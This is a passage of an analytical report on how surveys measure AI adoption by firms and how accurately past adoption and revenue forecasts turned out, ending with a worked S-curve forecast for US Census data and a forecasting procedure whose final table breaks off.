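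*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines the Atlanta answers with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia, for nearly 6,000 executives in all. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, instead counts the customers that pay for an AI product in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents Ramp's figures alongside those of the Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey.

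| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms with employees | Use in the last two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Use of generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI that month | December 2025 | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
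| Atlanta Fed | US executives, weighted by employment | The firm currently uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Weighting by employment matters because most firms are tiny. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% unweighted and 56% weighted by employment.

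Allen thinks differences of this kind are the most likely main cause of the gap between 18% and 78%, but Census Bureau data suggest they explain only part of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weight the Census answers by employment, which raises the figure from 18% to 32% and leaves 46 of the gap's 60 percentage points to other causes.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. The executives' survey lists specific uses, such as generating text with a language model, which may remind respondents of small trials that a general question would not. Allen suggests that firms in the Census survey may still take the question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. About one in ten Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, but leaving them out would raise the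 18% only to about 20%.

High adoption figures can also include very light use. The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. Among workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least half of workers use AI in 40% of occupations, but on less than 3% of job tasks.

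Ramp's data avoid the problem of wording but have other problems. They leave out firms that use only free AI tools and include firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's customers have also chosen online software to manage their spending, so they may be quicker than most firms to buy AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) apparently uses Ramp's data but describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad for a sample of Ramp's customers.

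The Census and Ramp figures are more consistent than they look. Between late December 2025 and September 2026, the Census figure rose from 17.7% to 23.8% and Ramp's from 46.6% to 55.9%. On the simplest S-curve, with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of adoption grow at a constant rate. The odds grew by a factor of 1.45 in both series. The closeness of the match is partly luck, but it is consistent with AI spreading at a similar speed in both groups, with Ramp's customers nearly three years ahead.

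The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has recently moved the other way. It reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 40.5% in the third, about where it had been the previous November (Brown 2026, *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*). Brown found no published explanation. One quarter is too short to establish a lasting decline, but a forecaster who used only the business data would have missed the drop.

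Britain's figures also depend on the survey. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. This headline figure leaves out smaller firms, 28% of which used AI. A government telephone survey in early 2025 found that 16% of firms used AI and another 5% planned to, according to Technopolis, a consultancy that worked on it. In the same year, 49% of businesses in an Institute of Directors survey used AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes a repeat of the government's telephone survey, with 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026. The repeat covered the same topics, so comparing the two waves is more useful for measuring change than comparing different surveys.

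### The Census question and its three wordings

The Census Bureau's survey is the longest-running frequent survey of AI use by American firms, but the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". By that definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

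That September, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed that the average AI adoption rate over six surveys, for firms with at least 250 employees, had fallen from about 14% in July to 12% (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Some of that dip may have been real. Allen's figures imply that roughly 440 large firms answered each survey, so the margin of error was about three points for a single result and a little over one point for a six-survey average. Allen also finds that adoption growth across all firms slowed in the second quarter of 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes a 1.6-point rise in December 2025 as the biggest since April, so Ramp's customers had also been adopting AI more slowly in between. But a fall over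 a few weeks was weak evidence of a lasting decline, and nobody can check whether it continued because the Bureau changed the question two months later.

The new question covered a firm's use of AI "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped to 17.3%. Ramp had argued for nearly a year that the old figures were too low. It quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring or accounting.

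Confusion can't be the whole explanation, though. Manufacturers know that they produce goods, yet their reported use rose by 159%, from about 5% to 12%, the largest proportional increase among the five industries Allen examined. They had probably been using AI in their offices and correctly leaving it out of their answers. The old figure was therefore low partly because the question covered fewer uses of AI. If the two series are joined, AI use appears to nearly double in two months, but most of that increase came from the new definition.

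| Wording | Period | All firms | Firms with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% | about 12% |
| AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% | no average yet |
| AI in any business function | early 2026 | 18–19% | about 30% |
| AI in any business function | to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| Super Intelligence in any business function | to October 18, 2026 | 24.2% | no average yet |
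| Super Intelligence in any business function | to November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | no average yet |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use among large firms at 37% by May 2026, again averaged over six surveys. Growth over the following months was broad, and by October average use was 23.3% even among firms with one to four employees, slightly higher than among those with five to nineteen.

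The latest rewording followed an executive order of September 2026. Since October 19, the Bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A respondent who takes the new term literally might answer no, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The question also has new examples, including generative SI for marketing and virtual SI agents for customer service.

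Two sets of results have been published under this wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who tracks the survey, lists them with the earlier ones. Use had been rising by about half a point per survey since July. At that rate, the two results would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%, but they were 0.9 and 0.6 points lower. With about 20,000 responses, the margin of error is at least 0.6 points. The new wording may have lowered the answers slightly, but it didn't cause a break like the one in November 2025.

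### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The share answering yes works as a forecast of adoption, with an exact definition and a date, from people who know their own plans. The table compares that share with later use.

| When firms answered | What they expected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Use to grow by over 25% in six months | It grew by 14% | Too high |
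| February 2024 | About 6.6% of firms by early fall | About 5.7% in September | Too high |
| January 2025 | About 9% | About 9% at the end of June | About right |
| September 2025 | About 14% | The question changed | Can't be scored |
| December 2025 | About 21% | 20.6% to 21.7% in June 2026 | About right |
| Spring 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% by early October | Too low |

The growth figures for 2023 come from TechInformed. The outcome for September 2024 is calculated from Allen's growth rate for the next twelve months. The 14% that firms expected in September 2025 comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). AI use as measured by the broader question passed 14% immediately, but that doesn't make the forecast right.

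Highfill and Samuels made a fuller comparison for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, where they work, reports that the average error was within two percentage points.

Forecasting AI use to within two percentage points was less impressive in the early years than in recent ones. When about 4% of firms used AI, a forecast of no change would also have been within two points six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' expectations were only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. In December 2025, a forecast of no change would have been about three points too low, while firms' expectations were almost exactly right.

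The evidence of forecasting skill is better for timing. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while current use was still on its old trend. Use sped up about six months later, at the beginning of 2025, a change that a trend fitted to past use would have missed.

Errors were larger in some industries than in the national figure. Firms in finance and in professional services underestimated their growth between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want more years of data before calling this a trend. The forecasts also look only six months ahead, which makes them more like a company's sales forecast for its next two quarters than a forecast of where an industry will be in ten years.

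### Consultancies and expert panels

Consultancies made longer-range forecasts, and the ones about spending have so far been too low. In September 2017 the research firm IDC forecast that the world would spend $57.6 billion on AI systems in 2021. In 2021 it estimated that year's spending at $85.3 billion, 1.5 times the forecast. In 2019 it forecast $97.9 billion for 2023, and in 2023 it estimated $154 billion, 1.6 times the forecast. IDC changed its categories between forecasts and estimates, so part of each gap may come from counting more kinds of product. It published the 2021 estimate more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so the spending that followed ChatGPT can't explain that error.

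Forecasts of how many companies would use AI are harder to score because surveys disagree about how many do. In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute modeled the spread of AI, and in its average simulation about 70% of companies had adopted at least one type by 2030. Adoption in McKinsey's own survey passed that level several years early, reaching 78% in a previous round and nearly 90% in 2026. But the Census Bureau finds that only a quarter of American firms use AI, so the simulation may still prove too optimistic. McKinsey's survey is a poor test of a forecast about all companies, because 36% of its respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

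The research firm Gartner forecast in October 2023 that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models, or put applications built on them into regular use, by 2026, up from what it estimated was less than 5% at the time. The forecast was probably right if "enterprises" means large companies and a single trial counts as use. Brown mentions a November 2026 survey by Genpact, which sells AI services, in which 79% of large enterprises said they already had AI agents in regular operation. But the forecast was far too high if "enterprises" means businesses in general. Anyone using it to estimate how many small firms would buy software needed to know which meaning Gartner intended.

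Expert panels have mostly forecast what AI would be able to do, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. Participants forecast, among other things, when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

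That is only one question, but the institute found that forecasts erred in the same direction on three other AI tests. People who had been well calibrated about politics were too pessimistic about AI progress, and the specialists did somewhat better. But the tournament is weak evidence about forecasts of adoption, because a system can win a mathematics medal years before an accountant has a reason to pay for it.

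### What OpenAI and Anthropic projected and earned

Revenue measures how much customers pay, which can rise quickly even when the number of users doesn't. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have mostly earned more than they projected. Their projections usually became public through the press, and the ones in the table come from reports by Reuters, Bloomberg, *The New York Times* and *The Information*. Annualized revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past year.

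| Company and date of projection | Measure | Projected | Result | Result ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Revenue in 2025 | $12.7 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, December 2023 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2024 | over $850 million | about $1 billion | 1.2 |
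| Anthropic, October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | about $9 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | over $30 billion by April 2026 | at least 1.2 |

OpenAI made its earliest projection within weeks of launching ChatGPT, when it had almost no sales to learn from. Its later projections were much closer, partly because they covered shorter periods. In March 2025 it also projected revenue of $29.4 billion for 2026, which will almost certainly prove too low as well. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and recent sales imply about $12.5 billion in the fourth. Even if sales in the first half had only matched the late-2025 rate of about $20 billion a year, the 2026 total would be over $32 billion.

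OpenAI and Anthropic have a much better record than the companies that merged with SPACs, most of which missed their revenue projections. But these two are well known because they grew so fast. A list of every AI start-up's projections would surely include many more failures.

Extending recent growth would have been less accurate than the companies' own projections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* cites Anthropic's report that its annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in January 2025 to $5 billion in August, or 26% a month. At that pace, it would have reached about $12.5 billion by the end of the year, 1.4 times the actual figure.

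OpenAI's revenue beat the company's projections in 2025, but it fell slightly short of its target for users. In December 2024 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the *Financial Times* that the company aimed for a billion users over the following year, which was a target rather than a forecast. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Even current revenue can be hard to establish. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios corrected this in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). According to its sources, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $20 on to the developer, the developer's revenue could be $100 or $20, depending on the accounting rule. Anyone who scored a forecast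 against the $70 billion would have used a figure 40% higher than OpenAI's usual measure. Comparing OpenAI's usual figure with Anthropic's is also misleading, because the two companies follow different rules.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate for different periods. Two flat months are too few to tell whether growth has stopped.

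OpenAI seems to have projected its losses much less accurately than its revenue. *The Information* reported in October 2024 that the company's projections implied a loss of about $14 billion for 2026. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone. The two figures may exclude different costs, but to stay within $14 billion by the newer measure, OpenAI would have to lose no more than $3.1 billion in the other three quarters combined.

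The company was thus spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. According to the Federal Reserve, OpenAI raised $58 billion in new capital from 2023 to 2025, which would cover a little over five quarters of such losses. Some of the spending is on research and future models, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells each answer for less than it costs to produce. But it does mean that today's revenue depends partly on investors' willingness to keep funding the losses.

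### Forecasts that can't be scored yet

The largest claims about AI concern productivity and jobs, and most are about dates several years away. Around the end of 2025, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years (2.25% among American executives). They also expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 69% to 75% over the same period. These forecasts can be checked around the end of 2028.

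Economists' estimates for the whole economy are much further apart, as Yotzov and colleagues show. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That would add about 16% to productivity over the decade, more than twenty times Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66%, though his measure of productivity also accounts for the capital that firms use.

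Such forecasts may remain hard to score even after their dates pass. Official statistics show how fast productivity grew but not how fast it would have grown without AI. The consultancy PwC estimated in 2017 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. This widely quoted estimate has the same problem and is also worded too vaguely to score.

In 2025, the median forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts was that generative AI would assist with about 18% of US working hours in 2030. Researchers can check this if they keep asking workers the same questions. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes another set of expert forecasts, by Karger and colleagues, that depend on how fast AI advances. If progress is rapid, the middle 80% of the range for the share of American adults working or looking for work in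 2030 runs from 54.7% to 62.3%, compared with an actual share of 62.6% in 2025. If progress is slow, nobody will be able to score that range.

Executives and workers also disagree about jobs. The executives expect AI to reduce employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees in the United States expect it to increase employment at theirs by 0.5%. The executives' estimate amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Payroll records will show whether these firms shrank, but a recession or a boom could easily change employment by more than either group expects AI to.

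## What the earlier industries imply for forecasts of AI adoption

Executives can say what they expect at their own firms over the next three years, but nobody has inside knowledge of what businesses in general will do by 2030. Forecasters therefore compare AI with earlier industries, and their choice of industry largely determines their forecast. They will want to raise the official forecasts if they have studied solar power and cut them if they have studied cultivated meat. AI resembles both in some ways, so it helps to work out which part of an AI forecast each comparison applies to.

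### How far each comparison holds

AI most resembles solar power in its falling cost. The price of an answer of a given quality has dropped steeply since 2022, and longer-range forecasts of AI spending and revenue have mostly been too low, as solar forecasts were. But AI users tend to spend what they save on better models and longer tasks, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same product whichever panel makes it. If the price of computing falls by 80% and an agent (a model that carries out a job in many steps) uses ten times as much computing as a chatbot, the job costs twice as much as before. A solar panel also keeps generating power for decades, while a firm can cancel an AI subscription next month. A learning curve can therefore help forecast the price of a fixed task, but not how many firms will use AI.

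Self-driving cars are a good comparison for AI that works unattended. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes getting the same result every time and recognizing a failure, rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which is useful, or might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which is much less useful. Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step job without an error 82% of the time, but at 95% per step, that falls to 36%.

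The comparison with robotaxis fails where a person checks the work. A law firm can use AI for first drafts long before it would let AI file a document that no one has read. Similarly, driver assistance spread to millions of cars while robotaxis were still rare. Assisted and unattended use of AI therefore need separate forecasts.

Meal kits show that subsidized use may not last, which matters for AI because OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses. But if the funding stopped, an AI developer could spend less on future models and keep selling access to its existing ones, and people could still run models that others have published for download. Blue Apron had no comparable options when it stopped paying for discounts.

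Customers also seem to come back to AI more than they did to meal kits. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI, and nearly 90% of those users used it weekly. A quarter of users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. But weekly use of a free chatbot is weak evidence that someone would pay for it. The definition of an adopter matters here too. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, so the number of adopters can't fall even if every customer quits. The bank reports current users separately.

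Forecasts for AI, like those for cultivated meat, rely on dates from people who need investors. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), a podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave even odds that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and a 90% chance that it would within ten. Founders of cultivated meat companies rarely gave probabilities, so his forecasts will be easier to score than theirs.

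His earlier forecasts have a mixed record, depending on whether one scores AI's capabilities or its effects. In 2023 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that in three years people would find it hard to tell an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks he was right. But Patel had assumed that such a system would also automate much of white-collar work, and it hadn't. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes the same pattern in a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted the technology very well but its social effects badly. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists have since taken up AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown.

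Revenue projections may need to be corrected upward instead. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately set their projections low so that they can beat them. That is speculation, but it fits the companies' results better than the usual assumption that promoters exaggerate. Halving their projections because cultivated meat fell short of its forecasts would have made them much less accurate.

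Cellulosic fuel and cultivated meat are otherwise poor comparisons, because neither had a product that worked at a price people would pay. More than a billion people already use AI, so there is clearly demand for it. The open questions are how much people will use it, for what, and at what price. Because the world has about eight billion people, the number of users can't grow tenfold again, although use per person can.

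AI can also speed up its own development, which none of the earlier products could do. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work 15% to 20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. This is one company's estimate of its own productivity, but if the effect keeps growing, forecasts that extrapolate past trends in capability will be too low. People disagree mainly about whether faster progress in the laboratory would also speed up adoption outside it.

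### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be important, and compare it to electricity. They divide AI's path into four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products on them, people start using the products, and organizations rearrange their work. They think the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

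Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which achieved little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once factories had rearranged their machines to follow the order of work and changed how they trained and hired people. A better motor would not have brought about these changes much sooner, and the two argue that a better AI model similarly can't change a hospital's liability rules.

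Software is a hard test of this argument because programmers took up AI early and face little regulation. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents led them to write eight times as many lines of code but publish only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this gap to the fact that engineers also have to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the same engineers could produce at most 50% more, so a 30% rise is about what one would expect.

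This is good evidence that writing code was not the main bottleneck, but weaker evidence about the future. A count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. The 50% limit holds only if AI can't help with planning or testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will hand over more decisions as models improve. They expect engineers to move on to harder decisions, which is plausible but still a forecast.

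They also object to the usual statistics on rapid adoption, because having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. But use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between quick and slow models automatically. A better product had removed the barrier without decades of adaptation. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but then apparently took a year to reach 200 million. That slowdown was temporary, as ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

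Anthropic's data on its Claude models offer some newer support for the slow case. In January 2026 Anthropic calculated that if recent trends continued, use per person would become equal across US states in two to five years. By March it had raised this to five to nine years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The gap between countries was also widening. The 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. These figures cover only Claude, and the estimate for US states is probably too unstable to plan on, since it roughly doubled in two months.

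### The case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious users. Hospitals may take years to approve a program that predicts infections, but a doctor can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. Because a chatbot works through ordinary language, people can fit it into their jobs much as they would an assistant. On this view, the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, because their competitors have to follow.

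Each side cites a survey of doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. That is a sixteenfold rise in the odds of use, while the odds for American firms in the Census data grow by about two-thirds a year. A change in the sample or the question is therefore a likelier explanation for much of the rise among legal professionals than ordinary diffusion.

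The fast case doesn't depend much on doctors or lawyers, though. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. The project expects these companies to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, with each generation of AI helping to build a better one. The resulting systems could then help remove barriers elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

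The AI Futures Project and its opponents also draw different lessons from self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor say progress was slow for two decades because safety forced developers to deploy the cars gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so progress was slow because AI needed far more practice than a person. On this view, the delay should shrink if future systems learn from less data. Such systems may learn to drive sooner, but much of Waymo's delay came from mapping, depots, permits and staff in each new city, and a faster learner would still need most of those.

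Amodei takes a position between the two. He expects adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast", because a large company's lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers must approve each new tool. He is unsure how soon very capable AI would bring in trillions of dollars, and his estimates range from almost immediately to about five years. He cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence of speed. It had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2023, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

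Anthropic's revenue growth sped up at first. Its annualized revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, it would have reached only about $19 billion. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose only from 17.7% to 19.8%. Anthropic also sells abroad and may have won customers from competitors, but much of its growth probably came from existing customers who spent more. Revenue can therefore grow at the pace assumed in the fast case while the number of firms using AI grows slowly.

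The evidence on productivity is less clear. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that an upward revision to the national figures was beginning to show gains from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found measurable gains in narrow tasks but called the evidence for whole economies early and mixed. A few quarters of faster growth can have many causes, so this evidence doesn't yet give either side much support.

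The argument is hard to settle because the two sides are partly forecasting different things. If 70% of firms used AI in 2030 but only to draft emails, Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that work had hardly changed. If most small firms never used AI but it transformed research at a few companies, the AI Futures Project could be right about what matters most to it. The share of working hours in which people use AI would test the slow case better than the share of firms using it. One study put the share of hours at 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected about 18% by 2030. The best test of the fast case is whether AI companies' own research keeps speeding up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

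So far the slow case has been more accurate about changes inside most firms, and Amodei's version of the fast case more accurate about revenue. Neither record is much help in predicting what a self-improving system would do, because the evidence comes from a period when AI made its developers only modestly faster.

### A worked forecast for American firms

Forecasting how many firms will use AI requires a long series of surveys that ask the same question. The Census Bureau asked about AI use in any business function in the same words in 24 consecutive surveys, and Kent Applied lists all the results. In the survey period that ended on November 16, 2025, 17.3% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 24.6% in the period that ended 322 days later, on October 4, 2026.

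On the simplest S-curve with a ceiling K, the ratio p/(K − p) grows by the same factor every year, where p is the share of firms using AI. With a ceiling of 100%:

1. The ratio was 0.173/0.827 = 0.209 in November 2025 and 0.246/0.754 = 0.326 in October 2026.
2. It therefore grew by a factor of 1.56 in 0.88 years, which is 1.66 a year.
3. A year later it would be 0.326 × 1.66 = 0.54, and 0.54/1.54 gives 35% of firms.
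4. After four years it would be about 2.45, and 2.45/3.45 gives 71%.

With a ceiling of 40%, the ratio rises from 0.173/0.227 = 0.76 to 0.246/0.154 = 1.60, equivalent to a factor of 2.3 a year. A straight line adds 8.3 percentage points a year.

| Assumption | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, ceiling of 100% | 35.1% | 47.2% | 71.0% |
| Straight line | 32.9% | 41.2% | 57.7% |
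| S-curve, ceiling of 40% | 31.5% | 35.8% | 39.1% |

The forecasts for 2027 are close together because all three curves pass through the same two points and have similar slopes today, at 9.4, 8.3 and 8.0 points a year in the order of the table. After 2027 the ceiling matters more and more. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. If the ceiling is 40%, American firms passed the halfway point in May 2026 and growth is already slowing. If the ceiling is 100%, they will reach the halfway point around the end of 2028, when growth would peak at nearly 13 points a year.

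The choice of end points makes little difference to the forecasts. The October figure was the highest in the series, but an S-curve fitted to all 24 surveys, with a ceiling of 100%, still gives 34% in 2027 and 70% in 2030. Sampling error also has a modest effect. A margin of 0.6 points in each end point becomes about 1.5 points in the straight-line forecast for 2027 and about 4 points in the one for 2030.

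The choice of period affects the forecast more, because growth sped up during the year. AI use rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to April 19 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Based on the later period alone, the S-curve with a 100% ceiling gives 37% in 2027 and 79% in 2030.

This acceleration is also some evidence against a ceiling of 40%, because under that ceiling growth should have begun to slow in May. The Bureau's older question, about AI in producing goods or services, provides similar evidence. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) reported use of 3.7% in September 2023, and it reached 10% two years later. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio grew by a factor of 1.70 a year in that period, almost the same as the recent 1.66. With a ceiling of 40%, the factor would have risen from 1.8 in that period to 2.3 recently. The two questions cover different uses of AI,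 so they may well have different ceilings, and the match could be a coincidence.

Other data also suggest a ceiling above 40%, though none of them show where it is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were already using AI around the end of 2025. Most American firms are tiny, and many may never have much use for AI. But new firms keep replacing old ones. JPMorganChase found that 10% of the small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, while an older group took more than six years to reach that level. Much of this difference arises because ChatGPT didn't exist in the older businesses' first years. Still, if new firms use AI from the start, the share of firms using it can rise without any existing firm adopting it.

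A reasonable forecast for AI adoption is about 34% in October 2027, with a range of 30% to 39%. For 2030 the range is much wider, from about 40% to 80%. These ranges are judgments, and they assume that developers can still raise money and that the Bureau keeps asking the same question.

### A forecasting procedure

The same steps should work for other forecasts of AI adoption, in roughly this order.

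1. Write down the exact measure: the survey, the question, the group of people or firms, and the date. Say in advance what to do if the question changes. The Bureau has already replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so a scorer needs to know whether results under the new wording count. One possible rule is to accept them as long as the first few surveys after a change fall within a point of the earlier trend, as these did.

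2. Forecast capability, cost, use and revenue separately, then check that they fit together. Revenue, for instance, can stay flat while use grows if prices fall fast enough. Amodei's forecasts about programming show how easily readers confuse these measures. He predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, and says many people took this to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He also says the prediction came true "at least at some places", which would not satisfy anyone who had understood it as a forecast for the whole industry.

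3. Start from a base rate that matches the question. For use in the next six months, firms' own expectations are a good starting point, since Highfill and Samuels found that they were within two points on average. For the date when AI will do a job unattended, the launch dates of self-driving cars are more relevant, and nearly all of those were too early. For revenue, the developers' own projections have been low so far, but the usual record of young companies is much worse, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that this will last. Published claims about what AI will do to the economy in ten years have no good base rate, and deserve wide ranges.

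4. Make one forecast in which funding continues and another in which it collapses. Amodei explained how a collapse could happen even while demand was growing quickly. Developers have to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. If Anthropic had assumed that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, it would have planned for $1 trillion at the end of 2027. With fivefold growth, revenue would reach $250 billion, and the company would go bankrupt. For the Census measure, suppose use reaches 34% by October 2027 if funding continues, and 29% if a collapse halves its growth. With a 15% chance of a collapse, the overall forecast is about 33%. Publishing all the numbers lets a scorer judge the one whose condition came true. The cost and capability forecasts should assume the same collapse, since developers who run out of money will also train fewer models.

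5. List the data that would change the forecast, and decide beforehand how. By April 2027 the three curves in the worked example will still be only about a point apart, so a single survey can't distinguish them. By October 2028 the highest and lowest will be 11 points apart.

| New data | Change to the forecast |
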